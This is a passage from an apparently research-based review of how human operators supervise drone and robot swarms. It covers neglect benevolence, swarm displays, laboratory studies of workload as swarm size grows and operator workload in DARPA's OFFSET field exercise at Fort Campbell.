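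A more ambitious design appeared in November 2026. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose a hierarchy that leaves the person with four jobs: setting the mission's intent, setting its constraints, handling exceptions and authorising actions. Everything else falls to three layers of software:

- The planning layer chooses a course of action, a target area and roles for smaller teams.
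- The action layer turns those choices into short flight paths.
- The navigation layer works out each aircraft's position, carries out its movements and reports deviations.

Explicit rules apply across all three layers. They reject any plan that lacks enough working aircraft or radio connections, prevent the planning layer from switching plans too quickly, and trigger a preset fallback if no normal option is acceptable. This could reduce r considerably, because the software would reorganise a team that had lost aircraft instead of leaving the decision to the operator.

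Grosvenor and colleagues have so far tested the multi-aircraft part only in simulation, and they did not measure an operator's workload. They also gave their trained controller its course, such as "left flank" or "disperse", so the tests did not show whether software could choose the course well. A mission counted as a success if at least half of the team's aircraft reached the objective. In scenarios it had not seen before, the controller failed every time at the first checkpoint and succeeded about 46% of the time by the end of a long training run.

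In a simulation of 200 aircraft at once, one graphics processor could update each aircraft about nine times a second. That test measured computing speed, not whether a person could supervise the aircraft.

In a separate comparison of two versions of the controller, the better version succeeded in 70% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the other, and 76% of its aircraft survived. At that survival rate, a team of 200 would lose about 48 aircraft. If each loss took the operator 30 seconds to deal with, all 48 would take 24 minutes, so the design depends heavily on treating most of the lost aircraft as expendable.

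The better version also had at least one collision in more scenarios, 3.9% compared with 2.1%. The controller treats keeping aircraft apart as one goal among several, so it can accept a higher risk of collision to improve the chance of success. Grosvenor and colleagues want to replace that goal with a hard rule that a separate program checks. The rule should prevent some collisions, but it could also leave more aircraft waiting for a safe route, and the operator would have to handle any that the software couldn't free.

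## Can an operator know when a swarm needs attention?

Exceptions trigger an alert, but often there is no alert and the operator has to judge from the display whether a swarm is going wrong or is only halfway through a manoeuvre. Fan-out models assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator neglects it, so with a single robot, stepping in is usually the safer guess. This assumption can fail for a swarm, because drones that coordinate with their neighbours need time to settle after a command, and a second command during that time can do more harm than waiting.

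### Neglect benevolence

Researchers call this neglect benevolence, the property of some swarms that they do better if the operator waits before giving the next command.

Suppose a swarm is 100 metres wide and closes half the remaining gap to its ordered width every 10 seconds. The operator orders it to narrow to 20 metres so that it can fly down a street, and plans to widen it to 60 metres on the far side. The swarm fits into the street at 25 metres, which it reaches after 40 seconds. If the operator gives the second order after only 30 seconds, the swarm starts to widen and is 45 metres wide at the 40-second mark. If the operator then repeats the first order, the swarm takes another 23 seconds to narrow to 25 metres, so it can enter the street 23 seconds later than if the operator had waited.

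Waiting can help even when the first formation no longer matters. Suppose there is no street, and the operator tells the swarm to narrow to 20 metres, then immediately decides that 60 would be better. The table shows how long after the first command the swarm comes within a metre of the new width.

| Time of second command | Width at that moment | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100 metres | 53 seconds |
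| 10 seconds | 60 metres | 10 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 40 metres | 63 seconds |

The swarm moves fastest when it is far from its commanded width. It therefore narrows to 60 metres quickly when the command is for 20 metres, but slows down as it approaches 60 when the command is for 60. An operator can easily miss the best moment to act, since waiting 20 seconds gives a worse result than not waiting at all.

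Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. The definition uses the rules by which the swarm moves, a measure of success such as the time to reach a goal, and one human command. A swarm shows neglect benevolence if there is at least one state in which giving the command immediately leads to a worse result than waiting. They proved that this happens in a class of linear systems, which includes the example above, and wrote an algorithm that calculates the best time to give the command.

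In a conference talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) gives two examples of commands that worked better when the operator waited. In the first, the swarm split when the operator redirected it immediately, and only four robots reached the new goal. When the operator waited, all the robots reached it. In the second, robots were changing formation, and the best time to give the command was at 20.6 seconds, while 10 seconds was too early. Sycara adds that an operator can meet some deadlines only by delaying the command.

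Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, though a student poster by Thome (2014), also titled *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the effect on small wheeled robots called TurtleBots. The evidence also concerns swarms whose members react to one another. CCAST's dispatcher gives each drone its own job, so its drones have less to coordinate among themselves. But a commander who cancels a survey while drones are still flying out to it could cause a similar problem, because some might turn back into the path of the rest.

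### Operators who had to wait

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when a slow radio link makes operators wait. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. When an operator ordered a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its direction with those of neighbours within 4 metres, until the robots in contact agreed. A separate command to keep 1.5 to 3 metres apart held the swarm together but disturbed the averaging if it came too soon. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could miss targets it passed over.

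Each person did one search without delay and one with a 10-second delay in each direction, so the effect of a command appeared on the screen 20 seconds later. A third search had the same delay, but the display also showed each robot's predicted path.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with projected paths | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

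Connectivity is zero when a swarm has split and rises as its members gain links. With the delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, because they were working from old information, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting improved the search. Walker's dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), later describes the same experiment as showing that frequent commands lower performance, which is a broader claim than the target counts support.

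The best time for a command also depended on what the operator wanted. Some people let the robots agree on a direction before adjusting their spacing, so the swarm followed the intended heading more accurately. Others adjusted the spacing early and often, and covered more ground with a less accurate heading. Both groups found about the same number of targets. Even with the delay, only 27% of spacing commands came more than 20 seconds after the change of direction, so people often adjusted the spacing before they could see the effect of the first command.

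### Learning when to act

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues tested whether people can learn when to give a swarm a new command (*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, 2015). Participants watched a simulated swarm move from random positions towards one formation and chose when to send it to another. The researchers compared these choices with the calculated best time. Participants learned to choose times close to the best one, and it helped them to see the robots' speed and direction as well as their positions.

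*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that people in that experiment almost always gave commands before the best moment. The nervous operator in the fan-out example also stepped in too early, but that only wasted time, whereas an early command to a swarm can undo progress.

Sycara suggests why the timing is hard to see. People recognise a group, such as a flock of birds, when its members move close together in the same direction and at the same speed. Robots changing formation head for different places, so those cues are weak when the operator needs them.

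Software could take over the timing, but a first attempt at helping people plan a swarm's behaviour did not work well. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to guide ten simulated robots around obstacles by listing behaviours in advance, such as "flock north" or "gather", and saying how long each should last. Eleven had the option of entering only the durations and letting an algorithm choose the behaviours. They used it for about 25% of their plans and completed 74% of the maps, compared with 77% for the other ten. The algorithm took up to 8 seconds to answer, and it could leave the swarm stuck behind an obstacle if the person allowed too little time. Frequent users found shorter routes, but they may have been better at the task anyway.

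That design left the timing, the harder part, to the person. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) presents an algorithm that chooses the order and duration of the behaviours. With such software, an operator could give a command at any time and the program would carry it out at the right moment. However, the calculation depends on an accurate model of the swarm, and wind or a blocked drone could change the best moment without the program accounting for it.

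### What people see when they watch a swarm

An operator watching hundreds of drones can't follow them all, but can perceive the swarm's centre, spread, heading and overall behaviour. Brown and colleagues, who ran the experiment with four flocks, call this the collective state. They propose that it is the basic thing a person perceives in a swarm, and that this is an invariant, meaning it should hold for many different swarms.

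The simulated swarms moved either as a flock, with all the agents travelling in roughly the same direction, or as a torus, with the agents circling a nearly stationary centre. Both patterns tended to recover from small disturbances, so a person could leave the swarm alone without it falling apart. The person only had to keep track of which of the two states the swarm was in, instead of the positions of 100 agents.

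If people manage swarms through their collective state, they should be able to recognise that state from a sample of agents, adjust it and switch the swarm to another. Brown and colleagues present evidence for all three abilities but acknowledge that confirming a theory's consequences doesn't prove the theory. They didn't directly measure what people perceived, and they tested switching with a simulated operator.

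That switching test also produced a clear case of neglect benevolence. The simulated operator tried to turn a flock into a torus by making some of the agents steer towards a point for up to 200 seconds. The agents often circled the point in opposite directions, which kept the torus from forming. Once the operator stopped interfering, the agents formed the torus on their own. A person watching the first 200 seconds could easily have concluded that the command had failed and given another.

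The second invariant is the balance between span and persistence. It applies to watching a swarm as well as steering it, because an operator who sees fewer agents has to watch them for longer. In one illustration, observing 20% of the swarm for two time steps revealed its state about as well as observing 2% for twenty. With 100 agents, each gives 40 sightings.

In the four-flock experiment, software needed 0.2 seconds to estimate a flock's direction to within 5 degrees when it could see 20 agents. With only two visible, a tenth as many, it needed 7.2 seconds, 36 times as long. People took so long to estimate direction this precisely that the researchers drew the software's answer on the screen, with dashed lines to show its uncertainty. A poor view may also help explain why longer visits raised people's workload ratings more than faster-drifting headings did.

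The balance is still a rule of thumb. An early attempt to turn it into a formal theory was inconclusive, and it is unclear how well either invariant applies to drones with jobs more complicated than moving as a group.

### What a summary leaves out

People can recognise a swarm's overall behaviour even when most of its members are not taking part. Walker showed 72 people 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, flocking or spreading out, while some of them moved at random. The share of random robots rose after each correct answer. On average, people could still name the behaviour when about 85% of the robots were moving at random. Several said they had let their eyes go out of focus to see the pattern.

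That skill is also a weakness in an operator, because a swarm can look as if it is working when most of its robots are not. At the 85% level, roughly 1,750 robots were not doing their job, yet the swarm was still recognisably gathering or flocking. The viewers knew which behaviours to expect, as an operator would after giving a command. They did worst on videos in which every robot moved at random, so they were less reliable at noticing that there was no pattern than at naming one.

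A display can summarise the swarm for the operator. One of Walker's designs shows an ellipse around the whole swarm, a smaller one around its middle half and a cross at the centre. Drawing this takes 34 numbers per update, however large the swarm is. Showing the position and direction of 256 robots takes 768, and the total grows with every robot, so the summary is also better suited to a weak radio link. In an earlier search task with 40 robots, people who saw only the swarm's centre and an ellipse for its spread found as many targets as people who saw every robot. Those who saw one robot's position at a time, updated every second, found significantly fewer.

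The way software calculates a summary of the swarm affects which problems an operator can miss. Walker's cross marks the midpoint between the outermost robots. If 99 drones hover together and one drifts 200 metres away, the cross jumps 100 metres, to a spot where there is no drone. An average position would move by only 2 metres, which an operator would probably miss. The two ellipses make the stray drone easier to notice, because the outer one stretches while the inner one stays put. But none of these measures can show that a drone in the right place has a dead camera, or that one in the middle of the group is surveying the wrong building.

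Operators therefore still ask for individual detail, especially when they have to find a fault. Showing every drone doesn't guarantee that they will find it, since most viewers in the faulty-drone experiment could not. A more useful display would show the summary most of the time and bring up the few drones that behave differently from the rest, although its designers have to decide in advance which differences matter. These choices also affect how people on the ground appear. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in disaster response, points out that sensors and displays determine whether someone shows up as a person in need, a responder or a threat.

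### Spare time without a signal

Neglect benevolence does not necessarily reduce the number of groups one operator can command. In the running example, each visit takes 30 seconds and a group then works alone for 300 seconds, so fan-out is 11. If each group spends the first 120 of those 300 seconds settling, fan-out is still 11, because an operator with 11 groups returns to each one 300 seconds after leaving it, when it has already settled.

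If the operator can't tell whether a group is settling or failing and stays to watch for the full 120 seconds, each visit takes 150 seconds and leaves only 180 in which the group works unwatched. Fan-out then falls to 2.2 (180/150 + 1). The drop comes entirely from the time spent checking whether the last command worked, since the drones are as capable as before and the operator gives no more commands.

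Giving the operator fewer groups can make the timing worse. With three groups, the operator completes a round in 90 seconds and could return to the first group only 60 seconds after leaving it, halfway through its settling time. Waiting would be best, but people tend to use spare time rather than wait, as those with only two robots did in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

Utilisation doesn't show this problem, because an idle operator may be waiting for the swarm to settle or may not know that anything is wrong. The usual 70% limit on utilisation leaves operators time to respond, but it doesn't help them decide when responding would help.

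A display could help an operator judge when a swarm needs attention. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests using three measures to estimate whether a swarm is ready for another command: the time since the last one, how accurately the swarm is holding its direction and how well it is staying together. If the display showed this estimate, an operator could see that a group is still settling and move on to another. Elapsed time alone would not be enough, because a group blocked by an obstacle might never settle.

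## What have laboratory studies of swarm size found?

As a swarm grows, commanding it as a unit saves the operator work, while exceptions and doubts about what the drones are doing add to it. Experiments that vary the number of robots can show which effect is larger, but few have tested people who watched a swarm or commanded it as a unit, and their results seem to conflict. People who had to monitor individual robots found larger groups harder. In one study of people commanding swarms, workload stayed level as the swarm grew. In another, people gave no more orders to 200 robots than to 50 but got worse results.

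### Watching robots without controlling them

For a doctoral thesis in Brussels, Podevijn studied how people react to robots they cannot control. Twenty-four people watched groups of 1, 3 and 24 small wheeled robots. They had no joystick, because using one might also have affected them and obscured the effect of group size. Sensors recorded their heart rate and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and they filled in a questionnaire about their feelings. Larger groups provoked a stronger response.

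The order of the groups makes this result hard to interpret. *Group size*, a guide to repeating the experiment written by the Brussels robotics laboratory IRIDIA, describes three 45-second sessions. One robot came out of hiding in the first session, two more joined it in the second and another 21 in the third, so everyone saw the largest group last. Their reaction to that group may have come from the sudden arrival of 21 robots, or from tension that built up over time, rather than from the number of robots. Getting used to the robots would have weakened their reaction.

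Arousal also differs from workload, since a person can find 24 robots exciting without having to do anything about them. Heart rate was especially hard to interpret in such short sessions, because the heart slows before it speeds up in an emotional situation. In this experiment, the slowing was stronger than the speeding up.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Hunt and colleagues asked viewers to name the colour of the drone that vanished during each seven-second clip. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. Another 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. The researchers compared clips with the same number of drones, so any difference had to come from the size of the swarm in the clip before.

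When viewers watched a ten-drone clip after one with eight, ten or twelve drones, they generally rated its workload highest after twelve and lowest after eight, although some of the differences were close to zero. Hunt and colleagues call the higher ratings after a larger swarm "workload residue" and describe the lower ratings after a smaller one as easing people in. Both effects weakened as the change in swarm size grew, and they had disappeared by a change of eight drones, which was also when increases began to reduce accuracy.

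If operators react the same way, an operator who loses a few drones may not feel relief at first, and one who receives eight more at once may overlook things without feeling busier.

Hunt and colleagues think a large jump shocks people into a mental reset, which removes the effect of the previous swarm. Several viewers did describe panic or stress when the number rose sharply. On a scale from 1 to 5, viewers rated their surprise at about 2.3 for increases and 1.9 for decreases, a modest difference.

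There are reasons to doubt the reset. In a preprint of the same paper, Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level. In the published version, they predicted that larger jumps would bring it back towards that level, and they counted the same data as support both times. The experiment is therefore better seen as suggesting the reset than as testing it. A simpler explanation for the residue is that people who have just rated a clip 5 out of 7 tend to choose a number near 5 for the next one.

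The samples were also small. In the second group, 18 people saw each change of size three times, giving 54 answers per change. With so few answers, chance alone typically moves an accuracy score by six or seven percentage points. The paper includes margins of error but no significance tests.

Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones a few at a time and to use larger changes to clear the residue. Their results support the first suggestion more than the second, because large increases made people less accurate.

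### One button for fifteen robots

An operator can command a whole swarm with one action and still have to watch every robot in it. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *From One to Many*, using 15 small robots in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.6 metres. Some robots drove at random and the rest stood still. Eighteen participants sat beside the arena and tried to keep the moving robots from crossing its edge. Their only control was a button that made all the moving robots spin on the spot for up to three seconds and then drive off in new directions.

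Each person did 24 trials, with 1 to 15 moving robots and sessions of one, three or five minutes. The trials were in random order, which avoids the main weakness of the Brussels experiment. People found the task harder and rated their arousal higher when more robots were moving. Most increases of two robots, such as from 11 to 13, made no clear difference, but larger increases usually did.

With a single robot, people felt that time passed more slowly than with any larger number, and they felt less absorbed than with most of the larger groups. This may be a mild form of underload.

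The button press took the same effort for 1 robot as for 15, so its command complexity was constant. The load still grew because every robot had to stay inside. If each robot spends 10% of its time close to the edge, independently of the others, a person with 15 robots has at least one to worry about 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵), compared with 10% for a person with one robot. Pressing the button to save that robot also turns the other 14, including some that were heading safely inwards.

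Kaduk and colleagues analysed people's reports about the task rather than how many robots escaped, so the experiment shows that the task felt harder with larger groups of robots, but not how much worse people performed.

### Commanding a larger swarm

The most direct evidence that collective command keeps workload steady comes from Pendleton's (2013) master's thesis at Brigham Young University, *Human-Swarm Interaction: Effects on Operator Workload, Scale, and Swarm Topology*. Pendleton found that workload stayed stable as the swarm grew but varied with how people influenced the swarm.

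The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* reports that workload was lower when people controlled a leader, which the other robots follow, or a stakeholder, which responds both to the person and to its neighbours. Workload was higher when they controlled a predator, which the others flee. One possible reason is that a person controlling a predator can split the swarm by accident and then have more than one group to steer. Kolling and colleagues cite related work in which leaders were better at guiding a flock that held together, while predators could divide it into smaller groups.

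Later experiments also found that the controls and the software affect the operator's job. In Yadav and colleagues' herding game, workload was lower with buttons than with a joystick, but it did not differ significantly between loosely and tightly bound flocks. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), one operator supervised four large groups of simulated robots, called collectives. Each collective had to pick the best of several sites, but the robots' original decision rule could favour poor sites that were easy to evaluate. A rule that corrected this bias let operators intervene less and made the difficult choices 25% more accurate.

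Neither of these experiments varied the number of robots, and neither did *Fluidic Body* (2026), in which people used hand movements to direct a virtual fluid that guided a swarm. Its designers expect the operator's hand to do the same work however many robots there are. They acknowledge that they have not shown this, because every evaluation used 16 robots and a proper test would need a larger fleet than they had.

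### The same number of orders, but worse results

Kolling and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on size. They compared selecting groups of robots with placing beacons, and also varied the swarm size, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 simulated robots. People had five minutes to collect information from objects that appeared at random places, among obstacles or in a building-like layout. Each object lost value until a robot found it.

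A swarm of 200 robots would normally collect more information than a swarm of 50, so the researchers made each robot in the larger swarms weaker. Robots in the swarm of 200 had a quarter of the collection rate and less than half the sensing and radio range of those in the swarm of 50, but together they could gather information just as fast. Five computer programs also ran the mission without a person, and none did significantly better or worse as the number of robots changed, so it is unlikely that the larger swarms were less capable.

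The table shows the share of the available information that each method collected. In the "no commands" column, the robots moved at random, as they would have if the operator had done nothing after launch. The last column shows the results of a program written for this task, in which robots spread out by avoiding one another and moved towards any information they detected.

| Robots | Selecting groups | Placing beacons | No commands | Task-specific program |
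|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 39% | 37% | 49% |
| 100 | 36% | 30% | 31% | 48% |
| 150 | 28% | 26% | 32% | 52% |
| 200 | 31% | 27% | 32% | 51% |

Participants performed worse as the swarm grew, particularly when using beacons. A linear fit to the raw scores falls by about 18% between 50 and 200 robots for selection and by about 32% for beacons. With 150 or 200 robots, the average participant collected slightly less than a swarm that received no orders.

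The number of orders did not rise with the size of the swarm. Operators instead applied each order to more robots, which is how collective command is meant to work. Performance still fell, and Kolling and colleagues suggest this was because operators had less precise control over each robot.

Another possibility is that people had no time to give more orders. With 100 robots, those who selected groups gave an average of 56 orders in five minutes, or one every 5.4 seconds. The number of orders people gave correlated strongly with their scores in the largest swarm (0.79) but only weakly in the smallest (0.11). This suggests that the larger swarm had more useful work for an operator and that most people did not get to it. The correlation can't establish this, because skilled people may both give more orders and choose better ones. The researchers did not collect workload ratings, which might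 have shown whether people were at their limit.

Shorter radio range is another possible cause. Operators could see and command only robots with a radio connection to the base, directly or through other robots. In the swarm of 200, each robot's radio reached 25 units instead of 60, so people had to keep a network of shorter links connected while handling more robots. This may have been difficult for people, although the programs did it without trouble.

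*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* tested even larger swarms in an online game. Players steered between 1 and 500 simulated robots, which all received the same command, to push an object through an S-shaped maze. The robots' combined strength was the same at every swarm size. Players finished fastest with around 130 robots, although the researchers had expected them to finish sooner with more robots.

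The researchers suspect that this peak depends on the relative sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles, so it may have little to do with the player. The website recorded only completed games, so if large swarms made more players give up, the times for those swarms would look better than they should. The game therefore shows that untrained people can steer hundreds of robots with a single input, but not how hard they had to work.

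### Steering the whole and tracking the members

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what the operator had to know. Command complexity counts only the operator's actions, so it leaves out the work of keeping track of the robots. The vanishing-drone task and the arena both required people to track individual robots, while pushing an object through a maze mostly requires knowing where the bulk of the swarm is.

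A larger swarm can be easier to steer as a whole but harder to track. Suppose wind knocks each drone off course by a random distance, typically a metre, independently of the others. These errors partly cancel out, so the error in the swarm's average position shrinks with the square root of the number of drones. But if about 5% of drones end up more than two metres off course, the number of strays to track grows in proportion to the swarm.

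| Drones | Typical error in the average position | Drones more than two metres off course |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 centimetres | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 centimetres | 5 |
| 400 | 5 centimetres | 20 |

The shrinking error helps an operator who only has to get the swarm to the right district, but an operator who has to account for every drone has a hundred times as many strays to find with 400 drones as with 4. Steering also gets easier only if the disturbances are largely independent, because a gust that hits the whole swarm at once would not cancel out.

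Experiments with displays support the distinction. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict what a swarm would do next. People who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it were as accurate as those who saw every robot. People who saw a few leader robots predicted less accurately. In the online game, players who saw the average and an ellipse finished faster than those who saw all the robots. Test players said following 100 robots was overwhelming. Players were slowest with an outline around the outermost robots, because a single stray robot could stretch the outline.

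The pilots in the study by Xu and colleagues controlled their drones separately, but as the number of drones rose from 5 to 15, their knowledge of the mission fell much less than their knowledge of the drones. Their average score on questions about the mission fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. They got better at naming the buildings where drones were working, though that question may have become easier because 15 drones are more likely to be spread over all five buildings.

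The pilots also changed how they worked as the fleet grew. One pilot rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first when he had five drones, but with larger fleets he concentrated on safety and left the planning to the software. Two pilots asked for a way to control drones in groups, such as all those inspecting the same building. Average workload on a ten-point scale rose from 4.2 with five drones to 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with fifteen. The number of satellite-positioning failures rose in proportion to fleet size, so part of the increase in workload came from handling failures rather than from having more drones to watch.

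The distinction between tracking individual robots and steering the whole swarm does not explain every result. Kolling's participants could command many robots at once and did not need to know where each one was, yet their scores still fell as the swarm grew. Their task was somewhere between the two, because new objects appeared all over the map and participants had to keep deciding which part of the swarm should deal with them. The number of objects didn't change with the number of robots, but choosing which robots to send may have become harder.

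### How much the studies can support

The table compares six of the experiments that varied the number of robots.

| Study | People | Robots | Length of each trial | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podevijn | 24 | 1 to 24 | 45 seconds | Body signals and feelings |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 | 4 to 24 | 7 seconds | Workload and noticing a lost drone |
| Kaduk and colleagues | 18 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 5 minutes | Difficulty and feelings |
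| Xu and colleagues | 6 | 5 to 15 | 7 minutes | Workload, performance and knowledge |
| Kolling and colleagues | 32 | 50 to 200 | 5 minutes | Performance and number of orders |
| *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* | Thousands | 1 to 500 | Until the player finished | Completion time |

Xu and colleagues measured all three things needed to test the ceiling, but they tested no more than 15 drones. The two experiments with more than 100 robots measured performance but not workload. The six studies therefore don't show whether commanding 200 robots imposes a heavier workload than commanding 20.

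Trials of a few minutes can also miss problems that build up over time. In the arena, people found five-minute sessions harder than shorter ones, whatever the number of robots. On longer missions, real drones could also run out of battery, lose contact or come back damaged. Kolling's robots did none of this, so operators had no exceptions to deal with, which favours collective command.

Most participants were novices, so the results probably understate what experienced operators can do. Kolling and colleagues also tested two people who had helped build the system. The one who selected groups of robots collected 48% of the information with 200 robots, more than the novices collected with 50. That person collected 60% with 100 robots on the same map, so experience raised the score without clearly removing the effect of size. The 48% and 60% figures each come from a single mission.

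Small samples are a particular problem for claims that workload stays level, because a small study can easily miss a real increase. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which had six pilots, the average workload rating for each fleet size has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The half-point rise between 10 and 15 drones could therefore be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the last five drones added no workload.

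### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would vary the number of drones together with the two things most likely to explain why size matters. It could combine:

- swarms of 20, 60 and 200 drones, with the same area to search and the same total sensing ability
- exceptions that either stay at a fixed total or increase with the number of drones
- a goal that depends either on the swarm's overall result or on the safe return of every drone.

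The number of groups would stay the same, because adding groups raises the operator's workload even if each order is simple. Trained operators would do the missions in random order, and the swarm would not change size during a mission. The researchers would record workload, performance and knowledge. They would also run each mission without an operator, because Kolling's results show that people can give many orders without improving on a swarm left to itself.

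Testing these combinations would separate explanations that earlier studies mix together. If workload stays level when the number of exceptions is fixed but rises when exceptions increase with the swarm, then giving orders to a larger swarm takes no more work, and the exceptions limit how many drones one operator can command. If workload rises with swarm size even when exceptions are few and only the overall result counts, then commanding the swarm as a whole gets harder as it grows.

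To show that workload stays level, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small an increase counts as none. Suppose they choose one point on the 21-point NASA scale, and the change in a person's rating between two swarm sizes typically varies by three points from one person to the next. If size really has no effect, they would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point change. With 24 people, they could rule out only changes of about two points or more. Completing all 12 combinations at half an hour each would take 80 operators a total of 480 hours, not counting training.

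## What happened when one commander ran about 100 robots?

The main field evidence on an operator's workload with a large swarm comes from the November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, where Adams and colleagues recorded the workload of two people who took turns commanding a swarm. The title of their paper asks whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different types, and they answer "Yes!" in the first sentence.

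### A mock town with printed targets

The exercise was the last in OFFSET, the DARPA programme that produced CCAST. The programme aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) names two contractors that built complete systems for OFFSET, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. Raytheon BBN led the CCAST team, whose commanders took part in the workload study. The user who controlled 174 vehicles belonged to the Northrop Grumman team.

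The training town was about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings among trees and power lines. Taranta and colleagues describe the organisers' scenario, in which an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion there. The swarm had to survey the town, use the results to find a high-value target, and secure it.

As targets, the organisers put up 1,901 printed markers, similar to QR codes, that represented doors, civilians, explosive devices, hostile fighters and pieces of intelligence. A drone's camera read the marker, and software looked up its meaning. Some markers had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby drone, which had to stop work until a medic revived it. For ground robots, the medic was another marker in the town. Neutralised aircraft flew back to the launch area and waited for a person to walk past with a Bluetooth device.

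CCAST's fleet had 139 small aircraft and 44 ground robots, according to Brown and Adams, and the most expensive model cost about $3,900. The team had hoped for at least 250 vehicles. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says the team deployed up to 250 at once, which is more than the 183 real vehicles it had. The team could also add simulated vehicles, which took orders like the real ones.

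### Inside the commander's headset

The commander worked in an upstairs room without a view of the drones and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, and the commander could turn, enlarge or move the model with a hand controller. The designers chose the model over a flat map because the drones had to inspect the sides of buildings and flew at different heights.

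Drones working on the same tactic shared a colour and a label, so the commander could handle them as a group. When the commander pointed at a drone, a symbol showed its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. A panel on the commander's left listed the tactics in progress, and one on the right listed hazards and discoveries. A count of the available vehicles was always visible, and sounds signalled important finds and losses.

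Shane Clark, who led the Raytheon BBN team, explained in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that each drone interpreted its own pictures and sent a notification instead of video, for example that it had seen a door or a hazard. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could carry few of them. Notifications gave the commander less to look at, but the commander had to trust the drone's interpretation.

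### From one button to one drone

The easiest way to command the swarm was to start a mission plan. The team wrote these plans before each shift and tested them in the simulator. A plan could contain many tactics. Some started immediately, while others waited for an earlier tactic to finish or for the commander to press a button. One press could launch dozens of vehicles. Each region of the town usually had its own button, so that drones bound for different places did not all leave together.

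The commander couldn't change a plan during the mission. If the swarm found something unexpected, the commander had to respond with separate tactics. The quickest way was to point at a building and request a survey, and the dispatcher then chose the drones. The commander could also give a tactic to every drone with a certain label, or pick each drone by its call sign.

The Northrop Grumman team worked similarly, with a laptop and mouse. In one mission, its operator deployed every available vehicle with only nine tactics and 14 shapes drawn on a map. Fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town, quadcopters followed a minute later, and the ground robots drove north a minute after that. The operator also had to mark no-go zones around trees missing from the digital map.

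### The people around the commander

One person commanded the swarm, but many others kept it running. CCAST's crew laid out the vehicles, swapped batteries by hand, ran the dispatcher and revived the aircraft. Safety spotters stood in the town with phones that vibrated when a drone came too close.

Some of the crew also did work that the commander would otherwise have had to do. A teammate chose the mission plan and tactics and passed on instructions such as which building to survey. Messages to and from the rest of the crew went by walkie-talkie, and the experimenter relayed any that needed the commander's answer.

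Northrop Grumman divided the job more formally. Its swarm commander watched the mission and chose what to do next, and a separate operator entered the orders. A health engineer, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff worked alongside them. The operator who controlled 174 vehicles was therefore carrying out the commander's decisions. DARPA's programme manager, Timothy Chung, described the same arrangement as "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*).

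### A workload score every five seconds

CCAST's team completed twenty shifts, and Adams and colleagues collected workload data in twelve of them. Because of rain, the team held four of those twelve in a hotel conference room, using only virtual vehicles. The other eight took place in the town.

The program described earlier used signals from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter to calculate a workload score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commander also rated their stress, fatigue and each component of workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

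The data had large gaps. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers set visual workload to a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The same model supplied speech workload for the shifts without usable microphone data. The noise meter failed in every shift, though in five it worked part of the time. Only 22% of the noise data from those five shifts was valid, and the researchers filled the rest with random values around the average, so the auditory score often reflected typical noise instead of what the commander was hearing.

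### Half an hour of overload in seventeen hours

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) reached the overload threshold. The paper gives 3.2% because it divides by the number of normal scores instead of the total. Each score covers five seconds, so the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders rated their own overall workload at an average of 33 out of 100, while the scores averaged 47.

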